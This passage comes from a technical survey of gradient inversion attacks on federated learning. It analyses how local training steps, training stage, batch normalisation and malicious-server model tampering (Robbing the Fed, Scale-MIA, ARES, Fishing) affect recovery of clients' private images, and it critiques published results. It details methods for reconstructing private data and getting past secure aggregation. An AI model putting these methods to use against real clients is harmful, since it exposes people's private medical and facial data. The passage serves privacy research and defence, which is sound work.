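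The low scores for replayed training are hard to reconcile with the earlier study, where the method reached almost 20 dB after 100 steps. One possible reason is that Baglin and colleagues trained their models with Adam, which a replay using plain gradient descent would not reproduce. A surrogate model does not need to retrace each step, and it requires much less knowledge, as the next table shows. All four attackers have the first and last weights.

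| Attack | How it deals with the hidden weights | What else the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues | Replays every step | Number of examples, batch size, passes, learning rate |
| Xu and colleagues | Assumes that they equal the first weights | Number of examples, learning rate |
| Zhu, Yao and Blaschko | Uses one point between the first and last weights | Number of examples |
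| Baglin and colleagues | Uses one point between the first and last weights | Number of examples; needs a generative model trained on public images |

Keeping the batch size and learning rate secret would therefore hinder attacks that replay the client's local training steps, but not attacks that use a surrogate model. A malicious server has more options because it can choose the client's starting weights.

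### The value of knowing the client's settings

Guo and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from replaying a client's training with the right settings. They attacked CIFAR-100 images with three versions of Geiping and colleagues' method. In strong simulation, the server replays the training with the client's learning rate, batch size and number of passes. In weak simulation, it uses different settings. With no simulation, it treats the update as a single gradient.

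| Passes | Batch size | PSNR: strong | Weak | None | LPIPS: strong | Weak | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.02 | 12.26 | 11.40 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 8 | 14.11 | 11.75 | 11.53 | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.251 |
| 1 | 16 | 14.50 | 12.26 | 11.57 | 0.132 | 0.152 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 1 | 12.13 | 11.08 | 11.30 | 0.170 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.99 | 12.36 | 11.44 | 0.149 | 0.162 | 0.288 |
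| 2 | 16 | 15.17 | 13.67 | 11.62 | 0.114 | 0.141 | 0.288 |
| 5 | 1 | 11.51 | 10.93 | 11.48 | 0.182 | 0.236 | 0.248 |
| 5 | 8 | 14.58 | 11.63 | 10.48 | 0.123 | 0.193 | 0.305 |
| 5 | 16 | 14.85 | 12.22 | 11.03 | 0.114 | 0.170 | 0.328 |

With one pass, the weak-simulation results for batch sizes 1 and 16 have the same PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS to the last digit, which suggests a copying error. The entry for batch size 1 is probably the incorrect one, because it shows an attacker with the wrong settings beating one with the right settings. In every other row, strong simulation gives the best result on all three measures.

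Larger batches led to better reconstructions for the well-informed attacker because they reduced the number of local steps. This is the opposite of their effect on a single gradient. A client with 16 images takes 16 steps per pass at a batch size of 1, but only one at a batch size of 16. The attacker has to recover the same 16 images in both cases, but has far fewer steps to replay with the larger batch. The number of passes made little difference at a batch size of 16, which fits the earlier finding that extra passes do not protect against an attacker who replays the steps.

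Without simulation, LPIPS got worse as batches grew. PSNR stayed between 10.5 and 11.6 dB, below what a grey image can score, so these reconstructions mostly failed at every batch size.

Guo and colleagues conclude that FedAvg as used in practice can resist gradient matching without an added defense, and they recommend training with several local steps. Their results support this for the attack they tested, but the best LPIPS, 0.114, is close to the limit of 0.1 that Du and colleagues use. The comparison also does not include the order-independent penalty or a surrogate model. Attacks with those additions recovered far better images from smaller networks, so the recommendation may not hold against such attacks.

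### Medical images and batch normalisation

Networks with batch normalisation hide something else from an attacker who sees only the end of local training. After one step, the server can calculate the mean of the private batch from the running mean that the client returns. After two steps with the usual weight of 0.1, the returned value is

$$\mu^{(2)} = 0.81\,\mu^{(0)} + 0.09\,\mu_1 + 0.1\,\mu_2 ,$$

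where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means of the two batches. If the server sent 2.0 and received 2.5, the batch means could be 5 and 4.3, or 2 and 7. Each further step adds another unknown, while the server still gets only one value, so it can no longer be sure of normalising the dummy images correctly.

In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues measured the effect of local steps using chest X-rays. They attacked a pretrained ResNet-18 from round 90 of 100 because late rounds gave sharper reconstructions in their experiments. In one series of tests, the client took a single step on increasingly large batches, and in the other, it kept a batch size of 1 and took more steps, each on a new image. The attack estimated the changing statistics and started from an average X-ray computed from a public dataset.

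Similarity to the original X-ray fell in both series. The authors attribute the fall over local steps to errors in the estimated statistics, but each step also added an image for the attacker to recover. The curves therefore show the effect of training on more patients, not how extra passes over the same patients would affect privacy.

The SSIM scores also need a different baseline from those for photographs, because X-rays of different people look alike. The average X-ray alone had an SSIM of 0.37 with one of the originals, before the attack extracted anything from an update. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found nothing recognisable even in a reconstruction that scored about 0.5.

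Hatamizadeh and colleagues then compared nine simulated clients with 1 to 512 training images. Each client made one pass over its images per round, and varying amounts of noise were added to the updates. Only the client with one image, which therefore took one step, leaked more than the average X-ray already showed. Another client trained on eight images in a single batch, so it also took only one step, and its protection cannot have come from extra local steps. They recommend large training sets, large batches and many iterations over different images, although long local training can reduce accuracy when clients' data differ.

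## The stage of training

Clients usually keep the same batch size and activation function throughout training, but the model's weights change in every round. The same photograph therefore produces a different gradient in round 1 than in round 90. Most studies find that attackers recover less from the later gradient. The proposed explanations conflict, and some attacks work better on trained networks.

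### How far the gradient shrinks

Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, for which the error signal of the output neuron for class $c$ is

$$\delta_c = p_c - y_c .$$

Here $p_c$ is the predicted probability of the class, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. An untrained network with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1, so the error signal is about −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. If training raises the probability of the correct class to 0.99, its error signal becomes −0.01. If the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally, their signals fall to about 0.0011. Every error signal in the last layer is then about 90 times smaller. The chain rule carries these signals back through the network, so the gradients of earlier layers tend to shrink too, although training has also changed the weights the signals pass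 through.

The attacker can still recover the label, because −0.01 is still the only negative error signal. *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is possible even without the last layer's biases. The weight gradient for each class is its error signal multiplied by the outputs of the previous layer. Those outputs are never negative after a ReLU or sigmoid, so only the correct class can have negative weight gradients.

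Exact recovery by division also remains possible. In the earlier example, the input was (2, −1), the error signal was 0.3 and the weight gradient was (0.6, −0.3). If the error signal becomes 90 times smaller, the weight gradient is about (0.00667, −0.00333) and the bias gradient is about 0.00333. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient still gives (2, −1).

With noise, the server's estimate becomes less accurate as the gradients shrink. Suppose the client adds 0.001 to the first entry of the weight gradient. At the original scale, the server computes 0.601 / 0.3 and gets 2.003. After the shrinkage, it computes 0.00767 / 0.00333 and gets 2.3. The same noise now causes an error of 0.3 instead of 0.0033, which is 90 times as large. Noise that barely affects an attack in the first round can therefore stop it later, but it also distorts the small gradients that training still needs.

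Clipping, by contrast, has more effect when gradients are long, because it shortens only those that exceed a set length. Zhu, Yang and colleagues found in *Cracking Federated Privacy* (2026) that clipping worsened their reconstructions considerably early in training, when gradients were long, but had less effect later. Shortening a single gradient doesn't change its direction, so clipping wouldn't hinder an attack that compares only directions. It probably disrupted the part of their attack that matches the gradient's size.

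### Why smaller gradients are not the whole explanation

In *Beyond Gradients*, Usynin, Rueckert and Kaissis (2022) attribute the failure of attacks on trained models to small gradients, which they consider less informative. This explanation is reasonable for attacks that use the squared error. If all gradients shrink by a factor of 90, the squared error shrinks by a factor of 8,100. A smoothness term with a fixed weight then dominates the objective, and the search produces a smooth image that may bear little resemblance to the private one.

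However, Usynin and colleagues' attack uses the cosine distance, which ignores the gradient's length. If the client adds no noise, a shorter gradient alone does not make such an attack harder. The gradient's direction, or the way it depends on the image, must also have changed.

Guo and colleagues propose that the gradients of different examples become more alike. Their Proposition 1 compares two sets of model weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. For each private batch $i$, it counts the other batches $j$ whose gradients lie within a distance $\epsilon$:

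$$N_\theta(i,\epsilon) = \#\{\,j : \mathcal{D}(g_\theta(i),\, g_\theta(j)) < \epsilon \,\}.$$

Here $g_\theta(i)$ is the gradient of batch $i$ at weights $\theta$, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the attacker's distance measure. If this count is higher at $\theta_1$ for every $i$ and $\epsilon$, then data are harder to recover there, according to the proposition. Intuitively, many candidates fit the observed gradient almost equally well, so the search may end at a wrong one.

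The proof has a gap because it moves from a count of real batches to a conclusion about all the images the attack could return. Pixel values are continuous, so there are normally infinitely many such images at both sets of weights, and counting them cannot show which model is safer. The proof also assumes that the search could get stuck at every close match, which need not be true.

The choice of distance also matters. Making gradients 90 times shorter brings them closer together under the squared error, but an attacker could undo this by multiplying them by 90. Cosine distance ignores length, so only greater similarity in direction would explain why attacks that use it fail.

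Evidence on this point is limited. Guo and colleagues plot the gradients of CIFAR-100 images from an untrained and a trained network using t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data on a page so that close neighbours stay close. The trained network's gradients look more alike, but t-SNE does not preserve distances, so two separate plots can't show how much more alike they are. They also report cosine similarities of up to 0.97, but these come from batches with repeated labels and do not compare stages of training.

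The last layer's error signals can become less alike during training, even for images of the same class. In an untrained network, two cat photographs have almost the same error signals, with a cosine similarity close to 1. If a trained network assigns both a 0.99 probability of being a cat, but gives the remaining 0.01 to "dog" for one and "fox" for the other, the signals are (−0.01, 0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0, 0.01), with the classes in the order cat, dog, fox. Their similarity is then 0.5. If whole gradients do become more alike, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in features that become more similar within each class.

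### A harder function to search

Du and colleagues look instead at how the gradient responds to small changes in the image. Gradient matching works best when a small correction to a dummy image changes its gradient predictably. If the gradient changes erratically, the search is more likely to get stuck.

Their measure, Input-Gradient Smoothness Analysis (IGSA), takes $K$ random points $x_k$ close to a private image and computes

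$$\mathrm{IGSA} = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl\|J(x_k)\cdot\omega\bigr\|_2\right)^{-1}.$$

$J$ is the Jacobian, which contains the rate at which each gradient entry changes with each pixel. The vector $\omega$ weights the network's layers and is meant to give the most weight to those closest to the image. A high IGSA means the gradient changes little when the image changes slightly. In the nine networks that Du and colleagues attacked, reconstructions were acceptable while IGSA was high and tended to fail once it dropped and began to fluctuate.

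IGSA is an imperfect measure of smoothness because it depends on how steep the function is, whereas a search can get into trouble when the steepness changes abruptly. In the one-weight model, the gradient is $x^2$ and changes at a rate of $2x$. If the client multiplies the loss by 10, the rate becomes $20x$ and IGSA falls by a factor of 10, but an attacker who knows the loss can undo the change by dividing the gradient by 10. If the gradient did not depend on the image at all, IGSA would be infinite, but the gradient would reveal nothing about the image.

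The shrinking error signals make the Jacobian smaller, which should, if anything, raise IGSA. Du and colleagues saw IGSA fall, so the gradient must have become more sensitive to the image in some other way. Their curves are therefore evidence of a real change in the network, but IGSA alone can't show that this change stops the attack.

The two explanations seem to conflict, since one is that different images have similar gradients and the other is that small changes to an image sharply alter its gradient. They could both be true if each gradient combined a large part that most images share with a small part that varies rapidly from image to image, though neither study tested this. The attacker would then match the shared part easily but struggle with the rest.

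A rough function hinders only an attacker who has to search it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe a simpler attack for someone who suspects that the private image belongs to a known collection. The attacker computes the gradient of each image in the collection and checks which gradient matches the one the client sent. This can work at any stage of training when the client sends an exact gradient for a single image, even if the gradients in the collection are very similar.

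### Recovery over a hundred rounds

Du and colleagues made the broadest measurements of the decline. They trained three VGG networks, three ResNets, DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and Inception-v3 on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and attacked the current model in every round. The attacks posed more risk in the early rounds and became less effective as test accuracy rose. On VGG-11, the PSNR started high but stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. At 10 dB, the typical pixel error is about 32% of the range from black to white, which is usually worse than the error of a uniform grey image.

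Du and colleagues conclude that these attacks work only in the early stages of training. But VGG-11 may be unusually hard to attack. It has no skip connections, and Usynin and colleagues found VGG networks much harder to invert than ResNets even before training. The fifteenth round is therefore not a general threshold, especially since the number of local steps, the learning rate and the data all affect how quickly a model learns.

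PSNR may also exaggerate the decline. Zhu, Yang and colleagues noticed that reconstructions from partly trained networks often showed the right face shifted by a few pixels, which PSNR penalises heavily. Geiping and colleagues' reconstructions looked better after training even though their average PSNR fell.

Usynin and colleagues tried to improve attacks on trained models by giving the attacker images of the same class as the private image. Besides matching the gradient, the attack favours reconstructions whose activations and visual style are similar to those of the attacker's images. They tested it on a ResNet-9, with 32 target images from each of two datasets.

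| Dataset | Model accuracy | Gradient matching alone | With the attacker's own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 11.2 dB | 12.5 dB |
| Children's chest X-rays | 77.3% | 15.7 dB | 16.7 dB |

Usynin and colleagues argue that every stage of training is vulnerable, but these averages only weakly support that claim. A plain grey picture can score in the same range as the CIFAR-10 reconstructions, and X-rays of different patients already look alike. The researchers acknowledge that far fewer reconstructions succeeded than on untrained models and that many were noise. However, they show one clearly recognisable image from a model close to the end of training, so the average again hides the most exposed client.

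They also argue that the extra terms help because they do not depend on the length of the gradient. If that were the main reason, the terms should help more after training, but they helped less. On CIFAR-10, the improvement was 1.8 dB in their test across architectures and 1.3 dB on the trained network. On the X-rays, it was 2.2 dB and 1.0 dB.

### Attacks that succeed on trained networks

Geiping and colleagues reached 20.1 dB on a trained ResNet-18, so training does not always prevent gradient matching. Hatamizadeh and colleagues got sharper chest X-rays from late rounds than from early ones. One possible reason is that a network's running averages reflect the statistics of X-rays better after it has trained on many of them, which would give an attack that uses batch normalisation statistics a stronger prior.

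Guo and colleagues found that training the model made their main gradient-matching attack less accurate. In their text and summary table, they report that training did not affect LTI, an attack that trains a separate network to turn gradients into images. But in the caption of a supplementary figure, they write that LTI performed worse on better-trained models. The study therefore provides no firm evidence that learned inverters such as LTI are unaffected by training stage.

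In Fishing, a malicious server changes the weights to isolate one example's gradient. This attack, by contrast, produced better images from trained networks, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the networks' better features. The server also lowers the model's confidence in the target class, which makes the error signals large again. A client can't rely on a well-trained model for protection if the server can change the model before sending it out.

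In the most recent comparison, Zhu, Yang and colleagues test seven attacks on single CelebA-HQ faces of 224 × 224 pixels. iDLG and SAPAG match the size of the gradient entries, three older attacks match only the gradient's direction, and FedLeak matches both. The new attack matches the direction first and adds the size in a second stage. The table gives the average LPIPS for a ResNet-18 with random weights and for one trained to 77.3% accuracy.

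| Attack | What it matches | Random weights | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| iDLG | Size | 0.957 | 1.013 |
| SAPAG | Size | 1.230 | 1.312 |
| Geiping and colleagues | Direction | 0.902 | 0.407 |
| Xu and colleagues | Direction | 1.153 | 0.498 |
| Ye and colleagues | Direction | 0.608 | 0.506 |
| FedLeak | Both | 0.712 | 0.575 |
| Zhu, Yang and colleagues | Direction, then both | 0.445 | 0.292 |

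Both attacks that match only the gradient's size did worse on the trained model, and all five that match its direction did better. This fits the calculation above, in which shorter gradients harm attacks based on squared error but not those based on cosine distance.

The table compares two networks that began from different weights, so it does not prove that training made the network leak more. The trained model started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, whereas the random weights came from a distribution that is unusually hard to attack.

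Zhu, Yang and colleagues tested attacks at several stages of training and found that leakage fell on small images. On CIFAR-10, their attack reached 47.7 dB with random weights, but no attack averaged more than 33.0 dB over five checkpoints between 12% and 95% accuracy. An image at 33 dB has a typical pixel error of about 2%, so the best attack still produced very close copies. On CelebA-HQ, no attack averaged more than 14.4 dB over five checkpoints, and their attack was sometimes slightly worse than an older one at intermediate stages.

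### Not all untrained networks are alike

Zhu, Yang and colleagues show that the choice of random starting weights can affect leakage as much as training does, although studies that compare trained and untrained networks usually treat "untrained" as a single condition. They applied Geiping and colleagues' attack to 20 images from each of two datasets, using a ResNet-18 with four kinds of starting weights. Sparsity here is the share of zeros in the gradient.

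| Starting weights | CIFAR-10: sparsity | PSNR (dB) | CelebA-HQ: sparsity | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform distribution | 0.241 | 37.90 | 0.203 | 18.91 |
| Random, orthogonal | 0.266 | 28.20 | 0.213 | 17.03 |
| Random, normal distribution | 0.284 | 22.65 | 0.240 | 13.32 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | – | – | 0.344 | 11.16 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the distribution of the random weights lowered the score by 15 dB, compared with a 6 dB drop when Geiping and colleagues trained a small ResNet. Du and colleagues had already criticised earlier studies for drawing starting weights from a wide uniform distribution because this made reconstruction easier. A study that starts with easily attacked weights will tend to find a larger privacy benefit from training.

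Zhu, Yang and colleagues attribute the differences to sparsity. The correlation between sparsity and PSNR was −0.68 on CelebA-HQ and −0.48 on CIFAR-10, so a linear relationship accounts for about 46% and 23% of the variation in PSNR, respectively. The starting weights affect more than the number of zeros, so these correlations don't prove that sparsity causes the differences.

Their attack tries to compensate for sparsity in its first stage. It minimises the usual cosine distance plus a second cosine distance that covers only the entries where the client's gradient $g$ is not zero. In the second stage, it minimises

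$$1 - \cos(\tilde g, g) + \lambda \sum_j \frac{|\tilde g_j - g_j|}{1 + |g_j|},$$

where $\tilde g$ is the dummy gradient, $g_j$ is the client's $j$-th gradient entry and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. The denominator is meant to stop large entries from dominating the sum. For the usual entries far below 1, it is close to 1 and changes little, so the term mostly adds up plain differences.

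The second stage contributed most of the improvement, raising PSNR from 14.7 to 20.6 dB in a test on CelebA-HQ. The first stage slightly improved the structure of the images but did not raise PSNR. With normally distributed starting weights, the full attack reached a PSNR of 47.7 dB on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.5 dB for the best older attack. The average SSIM was only 0.894, which is low for such a high PSNR and suggests that the average combines near-perfect copies with some failures.

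A client therefore can't rely on difficult starting weights for protection. The test setup may also exaggerate how much these weights matter. Zhu, Yang and colleagues computed gradients in evaluation mode, where batch normalisation uses its running averages. In an untrained network, these averages are normally still 0 for the mean and 1 for the variance, so the layers do not rescale their inputs. In ordinary training, the layers would use each batch's own statistics, which would cancel much of the difference in scale between one set of random weights and another.

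The new attack's advantage also depends on small batches. At batch sizes of 16 and 32, it did about as well as the strongest older attack, and most reconstructions were blurred.

### Examples the model still gets wrong

A model's average confidence is a poor guide to its confidence on a particular example. In a batch of 32 images late in training, for example, the model might assign the correct class a probability of 0.99 for 31 images but only 0.1 for the other. The error signals for the correct classes would then have a size of 0.01 for each of the 31 images and 0.9 for the remaining one, so that one image would account for about 74% of the total (0.9 out of 1.21).

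If the rest of the gradient is divided in a similar way, this image is almost as exposed as it would be in a much smaller batch. The other 31 images are harder to recover because their contributions are small by comparison. Training can therefore shift the risk towards unusual examples, such as a patient with a rare condition, a face photographed in poor light or a record with the wrong label. Results from Yin and colleagues support this, since the share of images they could identify nearly doubled when they chose the images with the largest gradients in their class.

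The model also usually fits new clients' data less well than data it has trained on. Usynin and colleagues and Zhu, Yang and colleagues both attacked trained models using images outside the training data. This is a realistic test for a client that joins late, and a model with 77.3% test accuracy misclassifies more than a fifth of such images. A client that has trained on the same images for many rounds will usually have smaller error signals, so these results may overstate its exposure in late rounds.

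### When a client takes part

Zhu, Yang and colleagues point out that if gradients leaked only early in training, a client could reduce its risk by joining later. In practice, the server chooses which clients take part in each round, and some clients have to train the early model.

A client is also likely to take part in at least one early round. Suppose that the risk is concentrated in the first 15 rounds, as with VGG-11, and the server selects each client with a probability of 10% per round. The chance of taking part at least once in those rounds is then $1 - 0.9^{15}$, or about 79%. Later training does not protect an update sent in those rounds, because an honest-but-curious server can store it and attack it at any time, including with methods developed after it was sent.

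A client that takes part in many rounds gives the server many gradients computed from the same data. Guo and colleagues note that the server can attack any of them. It can choose the round in which the client's data had the largest gradients, or combine several updates, as Xu and colleagues did. Measurements from a single round therefore underestimate the exposure of a client that stays throughout training.

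Clients with sensitive data could avoid the earliest rounds by joining after others have trained the model on less sensitive data. This would not help a client whose examples the model still gets wrong.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Many clients now start with a model pretrained on public data. Its features are well developed, but fine-tuning it for new classes usually requires a new output layer with untrained weights. The model's first predictions are therefore close to guesses, and its error signals are as large as in an untrained network. Because the first rounds of fine-tuning combine trained features with large gradients, pretraining does not remove the early stage.

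The experiments with ImageNet weights gave mixed results. In the test of starting weights, the pretrained ResNet-18 gave the lowest PSNR on CelebA-HQ, 11.16 dB. With batches of 16, the attack by Zhu, Yang and colleagues reached 9.5 dB with pretrained weights and 14.2 to 14.7 dB with the three kinds of random weights. But they report that attacks using the cosine distance could recover facial features from the pretrained network, so the PSNR may again understate what a person can see.

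Yin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that, according to Du and colleagues, had been pretrained with MoCo v2, a method that learns features without class labels. This pretraining does not teach the model which class is correct, so it does not by itself shrink the error signals. Du and colleagues consider the choice of network favourable to the attacker.

Guo and colleagues attacked LoRA fine-tuning and found that smaller pretrained vision transformers leaked less, which they attribute to the models' shorter LoRA gradients. Reconstructions of single CelebA faces scored only 10.27 dB with an LPIPS of 0.430, compared with 13.61 dB and 0.078 for single CIFAR-100 images, although they describe the CelebA results as relatively good for the attacker.

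In LoRA, each added component is the product of two matrices, one of which normally starts at zero. The gradient of the other matrix is therefore zero at the first step, because changing that matrix has no effect on the product. Both matrices have informative gradients only after the first step, so an attacker may learn more from the second update than from the first. None of these studies followed the same pretrained model through LoRA fine-tuning, so it is not known when the gradients leak most.

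## Attackers who alter the model or bring prior knowledge

A malicious server chooses the weights, and sometimes the layers, that a client uses to compute its update. It can choose them so that the examples in a batch remain separable in the update. Other attackers do not alter the model but know what the data are likely to look like. Several of the five settings have little effect on these attacks.

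### Sorting a batch into bins

Robbing the Fed, an attack by Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022), puts an extra linear layer in front of the network. All neurons in this layer have the same weights, so they compute the same quantity, such as the picture's average brightness. Each neuron has a different bias, which sets its cutoff, and with ReLU the neuron is active only for pictures above that cutoff.

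The server also gives all these neurons the same outgoing weights, so an example has the same error signal at every neuron it activates. Subtracting the gradient of the neuron with the next higher cutoff then leaves only the pictures whose brightness lies between the two cutoffs. This range is called a bin. If bin $i$ contains a single picture $x$, the server recovers it exactly:

$$x = \frac{\nabla_{W_i} L - \nabla_{W_{i+1}} L}{\nabla_{b_i} L - \nabla_{b_{i+1}} L} .$$

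For example, three pictures of two pixels each might have the pixel values (0.1, 0.3), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.7). Their average brightnesses are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their error signals are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Cutoff | Active for | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Difference from next row, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All three | (0.24, 0.24) | 0.6 | (0.1, 0.3) |
| 0.4 | Second and third | (0.21, 0.15) | 0.3 | (0.6, 0.4) |
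| 0.7 | Third | (0.09, 0.07) | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.7) |

Without the third neuron, the second and third pictures would share a bin, and the server would get their blend, (0.7, 0.5). To avoid this, the server estimates the distribution of brightness from similar pictures and spaces the cutoffs so that a picture is equally likely to fall into each bin.

Guo and colleagues tested the attack with 1,000 bins on 64 images from each dataset. The last column gives the number expected if each image fell into a random bin.

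| Batch size | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 63 | 64 | 64 | 63.6 |
| 32 | 60 | 61 | 64 | 62.0 |
| 64 | 60 | 60 | 61 | 60.1 |

The expected numbers come from a short calculation. With $k$ equally likely bins and a batch of $B$, the chance that none of the other examples falls into the same bin as a given one is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{B-1} \approx e^{-B/k} .$$

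(The formula that Fowl and colleagues published treats every possible set of bin counts as equally likely, which makes crowded bins too common. It predicts about 57 images at batch size 64.)

Resolution does not matter here because the inserted layer receives the pixels directly, and neither do repeated labels or the stage of training. However, the layer's size makes it conspicuous. For 224 × 224 images, 1,000 bins require about 150 million weights in the first inserted layer alone, 13 times as many as in all of ResNet-18.

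### Batch size relative to the number of bins

A larger batch still helps against this attack, but the protection depends on the batch size relative to the number of bins, which the server chooses. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this relation as a defence in *Aegis*. Each client generates synthetic images of the same kind as its own, computes a gradient from them and adds it to its update, so that synthetic and real images fall into the same bins. They tested the defence on three collections of small medical images, using batches of 64 real images and 1,024 bins.

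| Synthetic images | Expected share alone in a bin | Chest X-rays recovered | Abdominal CT | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 89.1% | 82.8% | 78.1% |
| 512 | 57% | 50.0% | 47.8% | 44.3% |
| 1,024 | 35% | 27.0% | 27.3% | 24.5% |
| 2,048 | 13% | 9.5% | 11.6% | 9.4% |

The measured rates are somewhat lower than the simple calculation predicts but fall in much the same way. The table shows that even with twice as many images as bins, about one real image in ten is still alone in its bin, although Zhang, Shi and colleagues write that such attacks succeed only while the batch is no larger than the number of bins. In their test on CIFAR-10, the 12.5% of images that the attack recovered had an average SSIM of 0.99, so the defence reduces the number of people exposed but does not protect those who still are.

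Diagnostic accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the accuracy without the defence. Generating one image took about five seconds, so 2,048 images take almost three hours, though a client needs to do this only once. The server can respond by adding bins, but it would need about 34,000 to recover 94% of the images again.

A client that copies this defence must also weight the synthetic images correctly. The convergence analysis weights every image equally, but the algorithm as written adds the synthetic gradient without scaling it. If that gradient is an average over 2,048 images, each synthetic image counts 1/32 as much as a real one in a batch of 64. With equal error signals, a bin holding one real and two synthetic images would then return a blend that is 94% real.

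Zhang, Shi and colleagues also tested whether ordinary settings would be enough. Robbing the Fed reached 119.5 dB with local batches of 32 and 102.2 dB with 128, and between 106.0 and 112.8 dB after one to five passes over the data. At all of these values, the reconstructed images are almost exact copies. But the clients trained with Adam, which should make the division fail, so the figures for several passes are hard to explain unless the attack had access to the gradients themselves.

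### Using layers the model already has

A client that knows the agreed architecture can notice an extra layer. In *Scale-MIA* (2025), Shi, Wang and colleagues therefore build the bins into linear layers that the classifier already contains. The server first trains an autoencoder on similar images. Its encoder compresses an image into a list of features, and its decoder turns the features back into the image. The server copies the encoder's weights into the convolutional part of the shared model and sets the following two linear layers to sort the features into bins. When the update arrives, the server recovers each example's features by division and passes them through the decoder.

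Secure aggregation does not stop this attack, because the sum of several clients' gradients is the gradient of one large batch. In tests on CIFAR-10 with eight clients and 1,024 neurons, the attack recovered 93% of the images from a combined batch of 64, 71% from 512 and 48% from 1,024. An image counted as recovered if its PSNR exceeded 18 dB. With 300 images in total, increasing the number of clients from 5 to 30 made little difference.

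The ratio of batch size to neurons again determines the share of images recovered. With one image per neuron, the attack recovered 48% from the network with 1,024 neurons and 50% from one with 512. Recovery can exceed the 37% calculated above because a blend of two images can also pass the 18 dB threshold if one of them dominates. Taking five local steps reduced recovery from a batch of 64 only slightly, from 93% to 91%.

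Shi and colleagues report that differential privacy with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 left the recovery rate for batches of 64 almost unchanged, at 93%, but the noise in this test probably did not provide the stated guarantee. Under such a strict guarantee, the server could barely tell from an update which of two images a client had used, so it could not have reconstructed nearly all the images in a batch.

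The attack needs images similar to the client's and two consecutive linear layers, which many ResNets and vision transformers lack. *ARES* describes an attack that needs neither. The malicious server can change the model's weights and biases but not its architecture, and it has no images of its own. The server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and sets the later convolutional layers to pass their input through unchanged. A linear layer then sorts the results into bins.

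The server still has to work back from these features to the image. For this it uses the fact that a few smooth wave patterns can describe most of a natural picture. It writes the image as $x = \Psi\alpha$, where $\Psi$ contains the patterns and $\alpha$ the amount of each, and finds

$$\min_{\alpha}\; \|\alpha\|_1 + \|h - \mu W\Psi\alpha - \mu b\|_2 .$$

The first term favours descriptions that use few patterns. The second term makes the image agree with the recovered features $h$, given the first layer's weights $W$ and biases $b$. The number $\mu$ approximates the average effect of the activation function.

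| Images | Batch of 32 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 105.3 dB | 94.2 dB | 42.4 dB |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3 dB | 90.5 dB | 37.1 dB |
| ImageNet | 104.9 dB | 90.7 dB | 41.6 dB |

Under the same restriction, Robbing the Fed reached only 13 to 18 dB, because ReLU removed the negative half of the values before they reached the linear layer. Collisions alone cannot explain the drop in the table at a batch size of 256, because about 78% of the images should still be alone in a bin of the 1,024-neuron layer. If those images had stayed at 90 dB, the average would be above 70 dB.

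Resolution made little difference, which the target network's design helps explain. Its only two convolutional layers neither shrink the image nor pool neighbouring values. The first layer turns three colour channels into twelve, so even if ReLU removes half of the resulting values, there are still twice as many as in the image, at any resolution. ResNet-18 reduces an image to 512 features before its linear layer, which would leave the attacker with far less information.

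The theoretical guarantee for the attack is weaker than *ARES* suggests. *ARES* converts a maximum MSE of 0.25 into a guaranteed PSNR of 54 dB, which is correct only for pixel values from 0 to 255. The theory is for normalised inputs, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the same error corresponds to 6 dB.

Changing the activation function did not protect against the attack in the tests. From the features of a single image, the attack reached 82.3 dB with GELU, 78.4 dB with ELU and 85.7 dB with SiLU, all smooth relatives of ReLU. Sorting a batch is harder with these functions because inactive neurons do not output exact zeros. The server gets around this by enlarging the weights, which makes the inputs to the activation function larger in magnitude. GELU turns −0.5 into −0.15, but it turns −5 into almost exactly 0, as ReLU would. With batches of 32, the attack reached 94.7 dB with SiLU, with 93% of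 the examples alone in a bin, and 101.0 dB with ELU, with 97% alone. There is no corresponding result for GELU. The ELU result also required the server to set the function's scaling parameter to zero, which goes beyond changing weights and biases.

### Making one example dominate

Fishing, by Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), does not try to separate the whole batch. The server alters the last layer so that the model has little confidence in a chosen class and a great deal in the others. Examples from the other classes then have error signals close to zero, and the target's gradient makes up almost the whole sum:

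$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B} g_k \approx \frac{1}{B}\,g_{\text{target}} .$$

If the batch contains several examples of the class, the server can also single one out by lowering the model's confidence for a particular feature. Multiplying the averaged gradient by the batch size $B$ then gives nearly the gradient of that one example, however large $B$ is, and the server uses gradient matching to reconstruct the example.

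The reconstructed image is therefore only as good as gradient matching on a single image. Guo and colleagues found that batch size had no effect, but that larger images and more complicated networks worsened the result. In the *ARES* comparison, Fishing scored about 12 to 13 dB at every batch size from 32 to 256, no better than a grey picture. Larger batches gave no extra protection there, but the attacker still did not get a usable image.

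A server can isolate a whole client in a similar way. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2022) showed that the server can send every client except the target a model in which one layer's ReLU neurons never activate. Those clients' gradients for that layer are zero, so the securely aggregated sum for the layer contains only the target's gradient.

### What a client can check

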